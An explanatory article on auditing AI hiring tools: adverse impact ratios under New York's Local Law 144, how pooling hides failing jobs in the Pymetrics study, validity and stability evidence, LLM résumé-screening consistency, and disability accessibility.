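Eightfold's matching model has by far the largest sample and the weakest demographic data. BABL AI lists 60.3 million applications without a recorded race and 16.2 million with one. About 66% of the applications with a known race scored above the median, although by definition no more than half of a whole dataset can. If Eightfold calculated the median over all its applications, then at most 46% of those without a recorded race scored above it. That would be strong evidence that people who don't give their race score lower.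 Alternatively, Eightfold may have counted scores equal to the median as above it, which would raise the rates because many candidates tie. BABL AI should have explained which it was.

The report also contains two errors. It gives men an impact ratio of 0.932, but their published rates work out to 0.96. It also lists fewer applications with "at least" one unknown characteristic than applications with no race recorded, which is impossible. The smaller number would make sense if it counted applications missing both characteristics.

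Eightfold's AI Interviewer uses one language model to interview candidates and another to score the transcripts. There was too little real data on race, so Eightfold had a language model play the candidates, using 12 personas such as "anxious" and "evasive". Only the candidate's name indicated race. The audit's lowest ratio was 0.902, for real applicants under 40, based on inferred ages. The lowest among the invented candidates was 0.939, which reflects a difference of five interviews between groups of 119.

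This is a useful test of whether the tool reacts to a name, but it can't show how the tool treats real groups of people, who may differ in their accents, work histories and ways of answering questions. BABL AI warned prominently that real interviews might give different results, but still gave the tool an overall pass.

PwC used its own applications but had not yet deployed the tool, so the data appears to be test data under the city's definition. PwC doesn't explain whether it ran the new tool on old applications or used the results of an earlier screening process. Results from an earlier process would give applicants no information about the tool. PwC also leaves out the number of people whose race is unknown, which the city requires.

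Part of that number can be worked out from PwC's tables, which include 3,668 more applications by sex than by race, so at least that many people gave their sex but not their race. Under Gerchick and colleagues' formula, the ratio for Asian applicants could then be as low as 0.75. But about 81% of these extra applications passed, leaving only about 700 rejections. Even if all 700 were Asian applicants, their ratio would be just above 0.80, as long as the highest group's rate didn't change. Knowing the outcomes of the missing people narrows the range considerably, although PwC's tables can't account for anyone who gave neither race nor sex.

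### Setting rules for the dataset

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas found that Local Law 144 lets a company use data from any place and period. They suspected from the population figures in some published audits that the applicants weren't from New York. They recommend using only data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

Recent data is better because tools and applicants change, but a strict 12-month limit would shrink already small samples. It matters more that all the records come from the version of the tool now in use. An auditor could also publish New York results next to national ones instead of discarding most of the data. Anyone commissioning an audit should agree on the dates, places, jobs and tool version before seeing any ratios, so that nobody can choose the dataset with the best result.

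Eticas also compares clients' results with census figures for the local population. This can reveal that a group is missing from the applicant pool, but census figures don't measure who was qualified for or interested in a particular job. A difference is therefore a reason to look at recruitment, but it doesn't prove that the tool is biased.

Auditors still depend on the vendor or employer to provide truthful records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators randomly select a small share of audited tools and run them together with the developers and auditors, to check that the submitted data matches what the tools do.

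## Checking each job separately

Suppose two employers use the same vendor, one to fill job A and the other to fill job B:

| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Black–White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 200 | 100 (50%) | 500 | 300 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Pooled | 1,200 | 700 (58.3%) | 600 | 340 (56.7%) | 0.97 |

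Job A fails the four-fifths rule, and its gap is statistically significant (z = 3.9). An auditor who pools the two jobs would get a ratio of 0.97 and report almost equal treatment. But the higher rate in job B does not help a Black applicant who applied for job A.

Pooling can hide a failing job even when no other job favors Black applicants. Suppose a vendor's tool screens for ten jobs with the same number of applicants and the same racial mix. For nine of the jobs, it recommends 60% of both White and Black applicants. For the tenth, it recommends 60% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants. The tenth job has a ratio of 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.96.

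Raghavan and Kim (2026) write that the four-fifths rule applies to a given selection tool or practice, but it isn't obvious what counts as one tool when a vendor builds hundreds of models. Bommasani and colleagues argue that each position should count separately, because the federal Guidelines apply the rule job by job and the Guidelines were meant to identify discrimination by a single employer.

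### What the 2026 study found

The study covered 4.2 million applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions over four years. For each position, the researchers compared every racial group with the group with the highest selection rate. After dropping positions with too few applicants of known race, they could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants and 883 for adverse impact on Asian applicants.

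Of the 772 positions, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap. Some of these could be false alarms, because even if every model were fair, 772 tests at the usual threshold would produce about 19 significant disadvantages by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by how unlikely they would be by chance and sets a stricter standard than the usual 5%. For example, the result ranked 80th needs a probability below about 0.5% (80/772 of 5%). After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact, and on average no more than about 5% of such findings should be false.

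That is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers picked the comparison group after seeing which group did best. This makes a large gap easier to find, and the correction doesn't account for it.

The corrected percentage better estimates how common the problem was across the vendor's business. The uncorrected one is closer to how many employers would have seen a failing result if each had tested its own job, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a regulator might investigate a single employer on the basis of such a result.

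These are the corrected results for the main groups. The last column gives an estimate of how many more of each group's applications the models would have recommended if that group had matched the highest group's rate in the positions with adverse impact.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
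| Asian | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |
| Women | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% | 1,218 |
| Men | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% | 49 |
| Black women | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% | 7,838 |
| Black men | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% | 8,610 |
| Asian women | 57 (6.7%) | 19.6% | 16,602 |
| Asian men | 45 (5.2%) | 19.5% | 24,434 |

There was little adverse impact by sex alone. The figures for Black women and Black men are much worse than those for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the researchers compared them with the highest of a larger number of groups. Even so, almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

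On average, the positions failed by a wide margin. In the 82 positions, the missing recommendations amount to 29% of Black applicants' 39,986 applications, so the highest group's selection rate averaged 29 percentage points above theirs. With a gap that size, the ratio of the two rates is at most 0.71, and it is 0.59 if the highest group's rate is 70%. For Asian applicants in the 47 positions, the average gap was 25 points.

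The researchers report that 23.3% of positions, which would be about 19 of the 82, accounted for 80% of the applications affected by adverse impact on Black applicants. A vendor that wanted to reduce the harm quickly could start with those positions.

Adverse impact on Black applicants varied by occupation:

| Occupation | Positions tested | Average ratio | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
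|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.646 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal | 11 | 0.821 | 3 | 2 |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.809 | 15 | 8 |
| Management | 34 | 0.873 | 9 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.834 | 24 | 16 |
| Office support | 41 | 0.828 | 5 | 3 |
| Sales | 64 | 0.937 | 5 | 2 |
| Other | 26 | 0.843 | 2 | 0 |
| No occupation recorded | 425 | 0.838 | 71 | 44 |

Averaging within an occupation hides nearly as much as pooling all positions. Only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8, and that average covers eight positions. An auditor who grouped similar jobs would have missed the 16 failing positions in business and finance.

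Some summaries of the study get the percentages wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of jobs in the dataset. The paper's own wording can be read this way, but 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions with known results. The remaining 974 positions have no known result, and 82 is only 4.7% of all 1,746. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to those 82 positions, but that is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%.

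### Why the study has two overall ratios

The pooled rates give Black applicants a ratio of 0.90 (0.525 / 0.583), yet the study's tables list their overall impact ratio as 0.839.

The difference arises because Bommasani and colleagues calculated ratios within each position and then averaged them. White applicants had the highest pooled rate, so their pooled ratio would be 1.000, but the same column lists 0.962 because another group had the highest rate in some positions. The researchers call the result a "microaverage", which normally means that positions with more applicants count for more. The occupation figures are consistent with that weighting, because they would combine to 0.843 if every position counted equally.

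The average is lower than 0.90 for two reasons. First, the researchers compared Black applicants with whichever group did best in each position. A small group can do best by chance, so even a perfectly fair tool would average somewhat below 1. Second, Black applicants seem to have applied more often to positions where the models recommended a large share of all applicants, which raises their pooled rate without closing the gap within any position. Dividing 0.839 by the White figure gives about 0.87, which suggests that each reason accounts for roughly half the drop. This is a rough estimate because the ratio of two averages generally differs from the average of the ratios.

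Neither number is wrong, but they aren't interchangeable. Anyone comparing this study with one of Harver's yearly audits should use the 0.90.

The researchers illustrate the masking with a tool that favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavors them for finance jobs, so that the two effects cancel out. Sarah Bana, a coauthor, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". The published tables show little evidence of this. Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, and in the "other" occupations, which appear to include warehouse work, the average ratio was lower for Black applicants (0.843) than for White applicants (0.906). The ten-job example above is probably closer to what happened. Most positions had smaller gaps or too few applicants to show one, and they diluted the positions with large gaps.

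### The vendor's own analysis

In 2023, Pymetrics's own researchers published an analysis of 60 models built for 26 North American employers. The models had scored about 400,000 applicants in 2019 and 2020. The average ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants compared with White applicants, 0.97 for Hispanic compared with White applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men, all above 0.8.

In that analysis, the vendor's researchers calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more minority applicants. Bommasani and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe it as reporting only aggregate results across all applications. But averaging the ratios can hide a failing job just as pooling all the applications can. In the opening example, job B has five times as many Black applicants as job A, so a weighted average of the two ratios would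 be 1.11, and the vendor's models would appear to favor Black applicants.

The vendor's researchers also reported that the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 52 models with enough Black applicants. If the ratios followed a bell curve around 0.93, about 10% of them, or five models, would have been below 0.8. Some of that spread would be due to chance, and the ratios may not have followed a bell curve. Still, the 10% estimate is very close to what the independent study found three years later, and a careful reader could have suspected a problem from the vendor's own figures.

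The main argument of the vendor's paper is that critics should compare algorithms with the hiring practices they replace. Large employers have used standardized tests for decades, and many of those tests have severe adverse impact. On cognitive ability tests, Black test-takers score about one standard deviation lower on average than White test-takers. An employer that passes half of its White applicants would then pass only 16% of its Black applicants, a ratio of 0.32. For work-sample tests, in which applicants perform tasks from the job, the ratio would be 0.60.

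Occupational psychologists came to believe that a test could not both predict performance well and avoid such gaps. The vendor's researchers reply that this belief rests partly on inflated estimates of how well the old tests work. They add that psychologists designed those tests only to predict performance, whereas software can try many versions of a model and keep one that is both accurate and fair.

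The comparison is reasonable, and it affects whether a plaintiff could point to a fairer alternative. If the realistic alternative is a test with a ratio of 0.32, replacing Pymetrics with it would make things worse. But the vendor's researchers acknowledge a gap in the evidence, because nobody gave the same applicants both a cognitive test and the games.

The argument also depends on what the employer would do otherwise, which for many would be to have recruiters read résumés. According to the Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*, an earlier experiment with invented résumés found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. Employers responded to about a quarter of those applications, so the ratio of the response rate for distinctively Black names to the rate for other names was a little above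 0.9, similar to Pymetrics's pooled 0.90. The two figures measure different things, because the researchers made the invented résumés equally appealing, while real players of the games may differ. Still, they suggest that the case for the games is much weaker against résumé screening than against cognitive tests.

A good average across jobs does not show that the ratio is acceptable for a particular job. In the 82 failing positions, the typical ratio was probably not much better than that of a work-sample test, which has the advantage of resembling the work.

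### Why models that passed before launch failed later

Pymetrics said that every model it deployed had passed the four-fifths rule on the bias group, and the 2020 code audit found that its standard process enforced this requirement. So, at least for models built by that process, something must have gone wrong between the test and the model's use in hiring for the job.

Bana told Smith that the study has no causal evidence but offered two guesses. First, how people play the games may act as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pop balloons, and someone near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Second, employers supply their current staff as examples for the model, and those staff may not be very diverse.

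Both could explain why a model favors one group, but not why Pymetrics's test missed it, because the test runs the finished model, including its proxies, on people whose race is known. The later failures must come from chance, or from applicants, a model or a cutoff that differed from those Pymetrics tested.

**Different applicants** are the most likely explanation for many of the failures. The bias group was a broad international panel. People who apply to be engineers at one company are a much narrower set, and the differences between racial groups among them may not match those in the panel. The overall recommendation rate is a hint of this. If the score is a percentile within Pymetrics's own pool of players, as some of the study's wording implies, about half of those players would score above 0.5, but the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position.

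The study's data could test this explanation further. Pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so it often used one model for several positions, each with its own applicants. If the same model had a ratio of 0.95 in one position and 0.65 in another, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, the difference would have to come from the applicants. The researchers had an identifier for each model but did not publish this comparison.

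Customized models may account for some of the rest. Clients could ask for a different fairness rule, and the four-fifths rule has less legal significance for employers based outside North America, who made up about 42% of those in the study. The researchers couldn't see how Pymetrics developed its models, so they can't tell which ones were customized, though a list from Pymetrics would show this.

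Chance variation in the applicant pool explains few of the 82 cases, because the correction for multiple tests removes most such results. Chance in the original search is harder to rule out, since Pymetrics reused the bias group for the final test. But with a panel of 10,000 and a cutoff at the 50th percentile, the standard error would be only about 0.03 for a ratio near 0.8. For a model with a true ratio of 0.71 to reach 0.8, its measured ratio would have to be three standard errors too high, which is possible in a search that tries many feature sets but shouldn't happen often.

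The cutoff doesn't explain the study's results. Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations, which appears to match one of the two cutoffs at which models had to pass before launch. Employers that interviewed only applicants in the highest tier may have had larger gaps than the study found. The researchers had every score and could have calculated ratios at a stricter cutoff too, but they reported them only at 0.5.

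Pymetrics had also said that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The 82 positions had an average of nearly 490 applications from Black applicants, which is usually enough for a retest to detect a gap this large. The retests for these positions either did not happen, came late, or used a different method. The dataset includes the date of every application and the model that scored it, so someone could check whether Pymetrics replaced the models in these positions and whether the ratios then improved. The study combines all four years for each position and doesn't address this.

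The most informative experiment would be to run the failing models on a fresh panel. Pymetrics did something similar in another part of the study, scoring a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 models. About 3.6% of applicants in the full dataset said they were Black, so the sample probably included only about 35 Black people, too few for a reliable ratio. With a few thousand people from each group, the same exercise would separate the explanations. If a standard model fails on the new panel, it probably passed the first time by luck. If it passes on the panel but fails on applicants, the applicants differ from the panel.

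### How far the findings reach

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected people who hadn't given their race and had to drop positions with too little data. If their ratios are correct, the number of people affected is indeed an underestimate. But including the applicants with no recorded race could raise or lower any position's ratio, and they didn't test by how much.

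Positions with few applicants were also less likely to show adverse impact. Suppose a job has the same selection rates as job A but only 200 White and 25 Black applicants. Its ratio is still 0.67, but z is 1.9, so the study would not count it as showing adverse impact. The positions that showed no adverse impact on Black applicants averaged about 166 applications from them, roughly a third of the average for the 82 positions that did. Some of the positions that showed none probably had a real disparity that the test couldn't detect.

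Geography complicates the results, especially those for Asian applicants. The study applied a US rule and US racial categories to worldwide hiring. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. If a position drew White applicants mostly from Britain and Asian applicants mostly from India, its ratio would partly reflect differences between countries. An auditor with good location data should repeat the calculation within each country.

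The study covers a single vendor whose games differ a lot from résumé screening, so it can't show how common adverse impact is in other tools. It also has no measure of job performance, so the researchers can't say whether the failing models picked better workers, or whether Pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked equally well.

The data ends in December 2022, four months after Pymetrics changed owners, and Harver may have altered the models since. In Harver's 2025 audit, Black applicants had the highest pooled selection rate of any racial group. That is encouraging, but a pooled result can't show whether individual jobs still fail. Harver did not respond to requests for comment from Fortune or the Financial Times.

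### Applicants rejected everywhere

The study also measured how often the models recommended against the same person for every job they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to exactly ten (only about 20 of 522 people), more than the researchers would expect if each decision were independent. This is partly because Pymetrics reuses an applicant's gameplay, so similar models use the same data. In the simulation with 495 models, at least 52 recommended each applicant, but applicants would have needed to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the earlier experiment with invented résumés and suggest that reliance on one vendor may be the cause. That comparison is limited because the invented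 applicants were equally appealing by design, while real applicants differ. Good recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The study has no measure of applicant quality, so it can't show whether the repeated rejections reflect consistent judgment or a shared mistake.

### Asking for results by job

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. New York's rules don't require this, and the city's worked example appears to merge all the data. An employer can still ask for it. According to HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana advises employers to require selection rates by position and demographic group in the vendor's contract. Confidentiality is a weak reason for a vendor to refuse, since each employer needs to see only the results for its own jobs.

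The report should list every job that used the tool, with the model, the cutoff, and the number of applicants and selection rate for each group. It should include jobs with too little data to test, because a reader who sees "no adverse impact in 12 jobs" needs to know whether the tool was used for 12 jobs or 60. If the auditor corrects for multiple tests, the report should give the results before and after the correction, as this study did.

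For a job with few applicants, an auditor can first combine several years of applications, provided the model and cutoff stayed the same. The next option is to combine jobs that share a model and draw similar applicants. Grouping jobs by occupation alone is riskier, as the business and finance positions show. If a job with few applicants has a ratio of 0.67 that could still be due to chance, the employer should recalculate once more people have applied instead of recording the job as a pass.

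## Testing validity, stability, disability and age

An employer with enough applicants could pass the four-fifths rule for every job by selecting people with a coin toss, but those selected would do the job no better, on average, than those rejected. A validity test is needed to learn whether a tool selects better than chance. New York's law doesn't require such a test, and none of the three outside examinations of Pymetrics included one.

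Real models can also treat equally qualified candidates alike but fail to pick the better candidate when one is more qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on pairs of résumés written for real job ads. In some pairs, one candidate had all of the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more. In others, the candidates were equally qualified, and their résumés differed only in wording and signs of race and sex. The models could pick a candidate or decline to choose. For software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 96% of the time, but it picked the better candidate only 72% of the time, and only 43% of the time when the researchers used real résumés.

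The best models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate about 90% of the time when one qualification separated the two, and 99% of the time when three did. When models went wrong, most of them usually declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, and vendors can now buy newer models than any in the study. But these pairs are easy cases, because each was built so that one candidate is better on paper, and they don't test whether that candidate would do the job better.

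### What counts as evidence

Most validity evidence comes as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Zero means no relationship.

- **Criterion validity** is the degree to which scores relate to a result the employer cares about, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. In the strongest study, the employer scores every applicant, hires without looking at the scores, and compares them with performance a year later.
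- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a tool measures the trait it is supposed to measure. The same people take the tool and an established test of that trait, and the two scores should agree. The tool's scores should agree much less with tests of unrelated traits.
- **Test-retest reliability** is the degree to which people get similar scores on different occasions. The same people take the assessment twice, perhaps a few weeks apart.

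Raghavan and colleagues explain that the federal Guidelines also accept content validity, which comes from testing people on tasks like those in the job. A coding test for programmers could qualify, but a game about popping balloons would be unlikely to, so a vendor of such games needs one of the other kinds of evidence.

A study of a French hiring game shows how easy it is to overrate construct evidence. In *A Serious Game for Soft Skills Assessment in Human Resources*, Boutrouille, Fichet and Dinet (2026) had 39 adults play Yuzu, a game their team had developed, and take a reference test for each of its three parts. The correlation of 0.89 between the active listening scores and the reference is less impressive than it sounds, because this part of the game is itself a questionnaire modeled on the reference questionnaire. For decision-making, the average scores on the game and the reference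 test were equivalent, although two tests can have the same average and still rank people differently. The teamwork scores had almost no relationship with the reference, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.13, apparently because most players chose the cooperative answers. The listening result therefore doesn't justify buying the whole game.

None of this shows that people who do well at Yuzu do well at work, and such evidence is scarce for games in general. *Virtual Reality and Gamification for Assessing Technical Aptitude*, a validation study for selecting surgical trainees, found only a few earlier studies of games for hiring. One, by Landers and colleagues, linked job performance to scores on a game measuring cognitive ability. That is encouraging for games that start from a defined ability, but it doesn't apply to Pymetrics, which fits its scoring to each employer's staff.

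### Why 0.72 is weak evidence

The model that the Northeastern team examined had an AUC of 0.72, meaning that it usually scored the employer's successful employees above comparison players. If all the analysts at a bank, good and bad, played the games cautiously because cautious people go into banking, a model could reach an AUC of 0.72 by rewarding caution and still do no better than chance at telling good analysts from bad ones.

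Running the model on employees who perform poorly would be a quick check. Pymetrics already asked clients for performance records, so many clients could have identified these employees. If the model scored good analysts above weak ones only half the time, it would have learned the traits that analysts share rather than those that make them good at the job.

Even a model that passed this check might not predict how well new hires perform. Current employees have experience that applicants lack, the worst performers may have left, and those who remained played the games without a job offer at stake. According to Wilson and colleagues, Pymetrics's process included studying the job performance of recommended candidates after they were hired. That is the right way to test prediction, but their audit didn't examine the results.

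### Range restriction and small samples

An employer that hires by score has no performance data on the people it rejected. Its hires all have fairly high scores, so their scores vary little, which weakens the correlation between score and performance, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.30 with performance among all applicants. If the employer hires the top-scoring fifth, its new staff will perform about 0.42 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The correlation among the new staff alone would be much lower. These figures assume that scores and performance follow bell curves. The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

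| Who is hired | Correlation among those hired | Hires needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.30 | 85 |
| Top half by score | 0.19 | 225 |
| Top fifth by score | 0.15 | 370 |
| Top tenth by score | 0.13 | 475 |

Few employers hire 370 people for one job. With 50 hires and a measured correlation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, so the tool could be useless or very good. Neither a vendor nor a critic can fairly cite such a result to settle whether the tool works.

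A vendor knows how widely all applicants' scores varied, so it can estimate what the correlation between scores and job performance would have been without the selection. It can also pool data from employers that share a model, provided they measure performance in similar ways. The cleanest method is for an employer to advance a small random sample of applicants from below the cutoff and see how they do. This would require extra interviews and probably lead to a few bad hires, but it would show whether the tool is screening out good people.

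### Would the same person get the same answer twice?

Pymetrics's software gives the same stored gameplay the same score every time, but that doesn't show that an applicant who played again a month later would get a similar result. If the correlation between scores from two sittings is 0.90 and the cutoff is the median, about one person in seven would get the opposite recommendation the second time. At 0.80 it would be about one in five, and at 0.50, one in three.

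Language models add another source of variation because they can rate the same answer differently each time. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models repeatedly rate ten sample interview answers on a five-point scale. The paper measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is high when ratings differ between answers but not between repeats. The correlation ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro.

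The low figures are partly another case of range restriction. All ten answers came from a popular guide to interviews, and 77% of the ratings were "Leaning Hire". When ratings vary this little, a small amount of noise is enough to produce a low figure. A stronger result is that GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model could change who advances even if it changes nothing else, so an audit should specify the exact model and expire when the vendor replaces it.

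A résumé's presentation can also change the result. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways, with the same facts but different wording, structure or layout. They compared candidates in pairs and checked whether the same person still scored higher after both résumés changed style. In six small open models, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the results changed. Not all of these changes would have made a better candidate lose her place, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and moving from a tie to a slight preference counted as a change. Large commercial models may change their results less often. An auditor can repeat this test cheaply on any résumé tool, without demographic data.

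One possible safeguard is to withhold a recommendation unless it stays the same when the candidate's answer is reworded. Alsayed (2026) tested this in *When AI Should Not Decide*, using three wordings of each invented interview answer. The rule blocked 11 more recommendations than the same system without it, but ten of the 11 had matched the reference judgment, which was partly AI-generated. Someone would have to review those 11 cases, and the study gives little reason to expect that the review would catch many errors.

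### The stability audit of two personality tools

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited two products whose vendors, Humantic AI and Crystal, claim they can infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. The team didn't need the vendors' agreement because anyone could buy a subscription. The two subscriptions cost about $3,000. Humantic AI noticed after a week and offered to collaborate, but the team declined to stay independent.

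The researchers collected materials from 94 graduate students at New York University and submitted them in different forms between November 2020 and September 2021. For each personality trait, they calculated how similarly the two sets of scores ranked the students. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, which a standard textbook calls the bare minimum for decisions about individuals, and preferred 0.95. The ranges below cover the different traits.

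| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's "steadiness" score roughly doubled for some students when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and fell by half for others. Humantic AI's scores were stable across file formats, but when a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, the software permanently connected the two. The researchers then submitted a page containing only the email address and got the same personality scores as before.

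The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is the most damaging, because both products let employers rank candidates from the two sources against each other. Humantic AI's figures in that row come from only 27 students, whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. Some of the other results can be explained without faulting the tools. People update their profiles over several months, and the team ran the résumés with added links four months after the originals. The students were also a narrow group, mostly in technical master's programs, which tends to lower correlations. But the narrow sample can't be the main problem, since Humantic AI's correlations between file formats were 0.98 or higher with the same students.

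Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. That is fair for the versions they tested, because a score that depends on the file format can't be measuring only personality. But a stable score isn't necessarily valid. A score based on shoe size would be very stable, but it wouldn't measure personality. The publisher of DiSC, the personality model behind both products, advises against using it to screen applicants.

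### Who publishes validity evidence

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues looked for validation evidence on the websites of 19 vendors. Only five offered any, and two of those just claimed to have validated their tools. Pymetrics had a small case study. By contrast, 16 vendors mentioned bias or legal compliance.

The evidence that does appear often comes from the vendor or its partners. A 2024 study of automated video interviews, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, thanks HireVue's data science team for its "close partnership on all of the research". Vendors have the data and good reason to do such studies, so their involvement isn't a fault in itself, but they may publish only the favorable results.

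With 50 hires, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If a vendor runs many studies of that size on a test with a true correlation of 0.15 and publishes only the significant ones, the test will look about twice as good as it is. In 2006, McDaniel, Rothstein and Whetzel looked for this pattern in the technical manuals of four test vendors and found signs of it in some of the data.

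Researchers disagree about how often weak results go unpublished. In a reanalysis of studies of structured interviews, described by Social Science Space (2012), the average correlation with performance was 0.34 in journal articles and 0.19 in other sources, though the researchers found only limited evidence of publication bias overall. *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis* (Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues, 2012) compared about 1,000 correlations from published articles with about 1,200 from dissertations and found almost identical averages of 0.227 and 0.228. That is good evidence about academic research, but vendors have more reason to withhold weak results because they could lose sales. An employer should ask a vendor for a list of every validity study it has started, including unfinished ones, with the sample size and result of each.

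### What industrial psychologists ask for

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the US professional body for psychologists who study work, issued recommendations on AI assessments in 2023. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, says the recommendations hold AI tools to the same standards of validity, consistency, job relevance, fairness and documentation as older tests. The review says a validity study should begin with an analysis of the job and then compare scores with later performance. It is not enough for scores to agree with recruiters' judgments, because a model can learn to copy recruiters' mistakes.

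A study should also check whether scores mean the same thing for different groups. Suppose women and men who score 60 are equally likely to be hired, but the women then perform better. The test underestimates women, which psychologists call predictive bias. Raghavan and colleagues point out that under the profession's principles, predictive bias is a form of unfairness but unequal outcomes alone are not. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, is based on outcomes. A tool can therefore meet the psychologists' standard and fail the rule, or the reverse, so an audit should report both results.

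The psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend have proposed a wider audit. *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Erdman, 2022) summarizes their framework, which has 12 components in three categories. The first category covers how a model is made, how it processes data and what it predicts. The second covers how people use the model, whom it affects and why. The third covers the cultural setting, respect for the people the model judges and the scientific quality of the vendor's research. By this framework, Northeastern's audit was strong on much of the first category but hardly touched the vendor's research, which is the part that covers whether the games work. The framework is a useful checklist, but it is so broad that few auditors could cover all of it alone.

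### Why group ratios don't work for disability

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and 40 of them say they have a disability. The tool recommends 180 of the other 360 (50%) and 19 of the 40 (47.5%), so the impact ratio is 0.95. But two of the 40 are blind and couldn't play the games, whatever their ability, because the games don't work with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. The ratio doesn't reveal this, because the other 38 have different disabilities and most had no trouble with the games.

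Larger samples wouldn't solve the problem, because disabilities vary too much for one average to be meaningful and many applicants keep theirs private. US employers generally can't ask about disability before making an offer. The Americans with Disabilities Act also protects individuals, not only groups, so one excluded applicant can be enough for a claim. It restricts tests that screen out a person because of a disability unless the test is job-related and necessary, and it requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

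Auditors therefore test accessibility by looking for barriers instead of calculating ratios. Testers with different disabilities go through the whole assessment using screen readers, captions or a keyboard without a mouse. They request an accommodation as an applicant would, and record how long it takes to get and whether it works. The auditor then checks which scored features a disability could affect. In a game that measures reaction time, a slow response might reflect a hand tremor and have nothing to do with the job.

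Pymetrics's games have built-in accommodations for color-blindness and dyslexia, according to Wilson and colleagues. An auditor would need to check that scores mean the same thing for players who use these accommodations as for everyone else. Extra time on a speed test, for example, can make the test more accessible but leave the score hard to interpret. Gray and Rice recommend that vendors tell employers which populations they haven't validated a tool for, and that employers tell applicants how to request accommodations. Applicants need those instructions before they start, since someone who discovers a barrier halfway through a timed game may already have a low score.

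### The complaints about Aon and HireVue

In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consulting company that sells hiring assessments. The ACLU argued that Aon deceived employers by marketing its tools as free of bias. Its complaint covered a personality questionnaire called ADEPT-15, an automated video interview and a cognitive test. The ACLU said the questionnaire could screen out people with autism, depression or anxiety because it asks about traits close to those associated with these conditions. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other screening.

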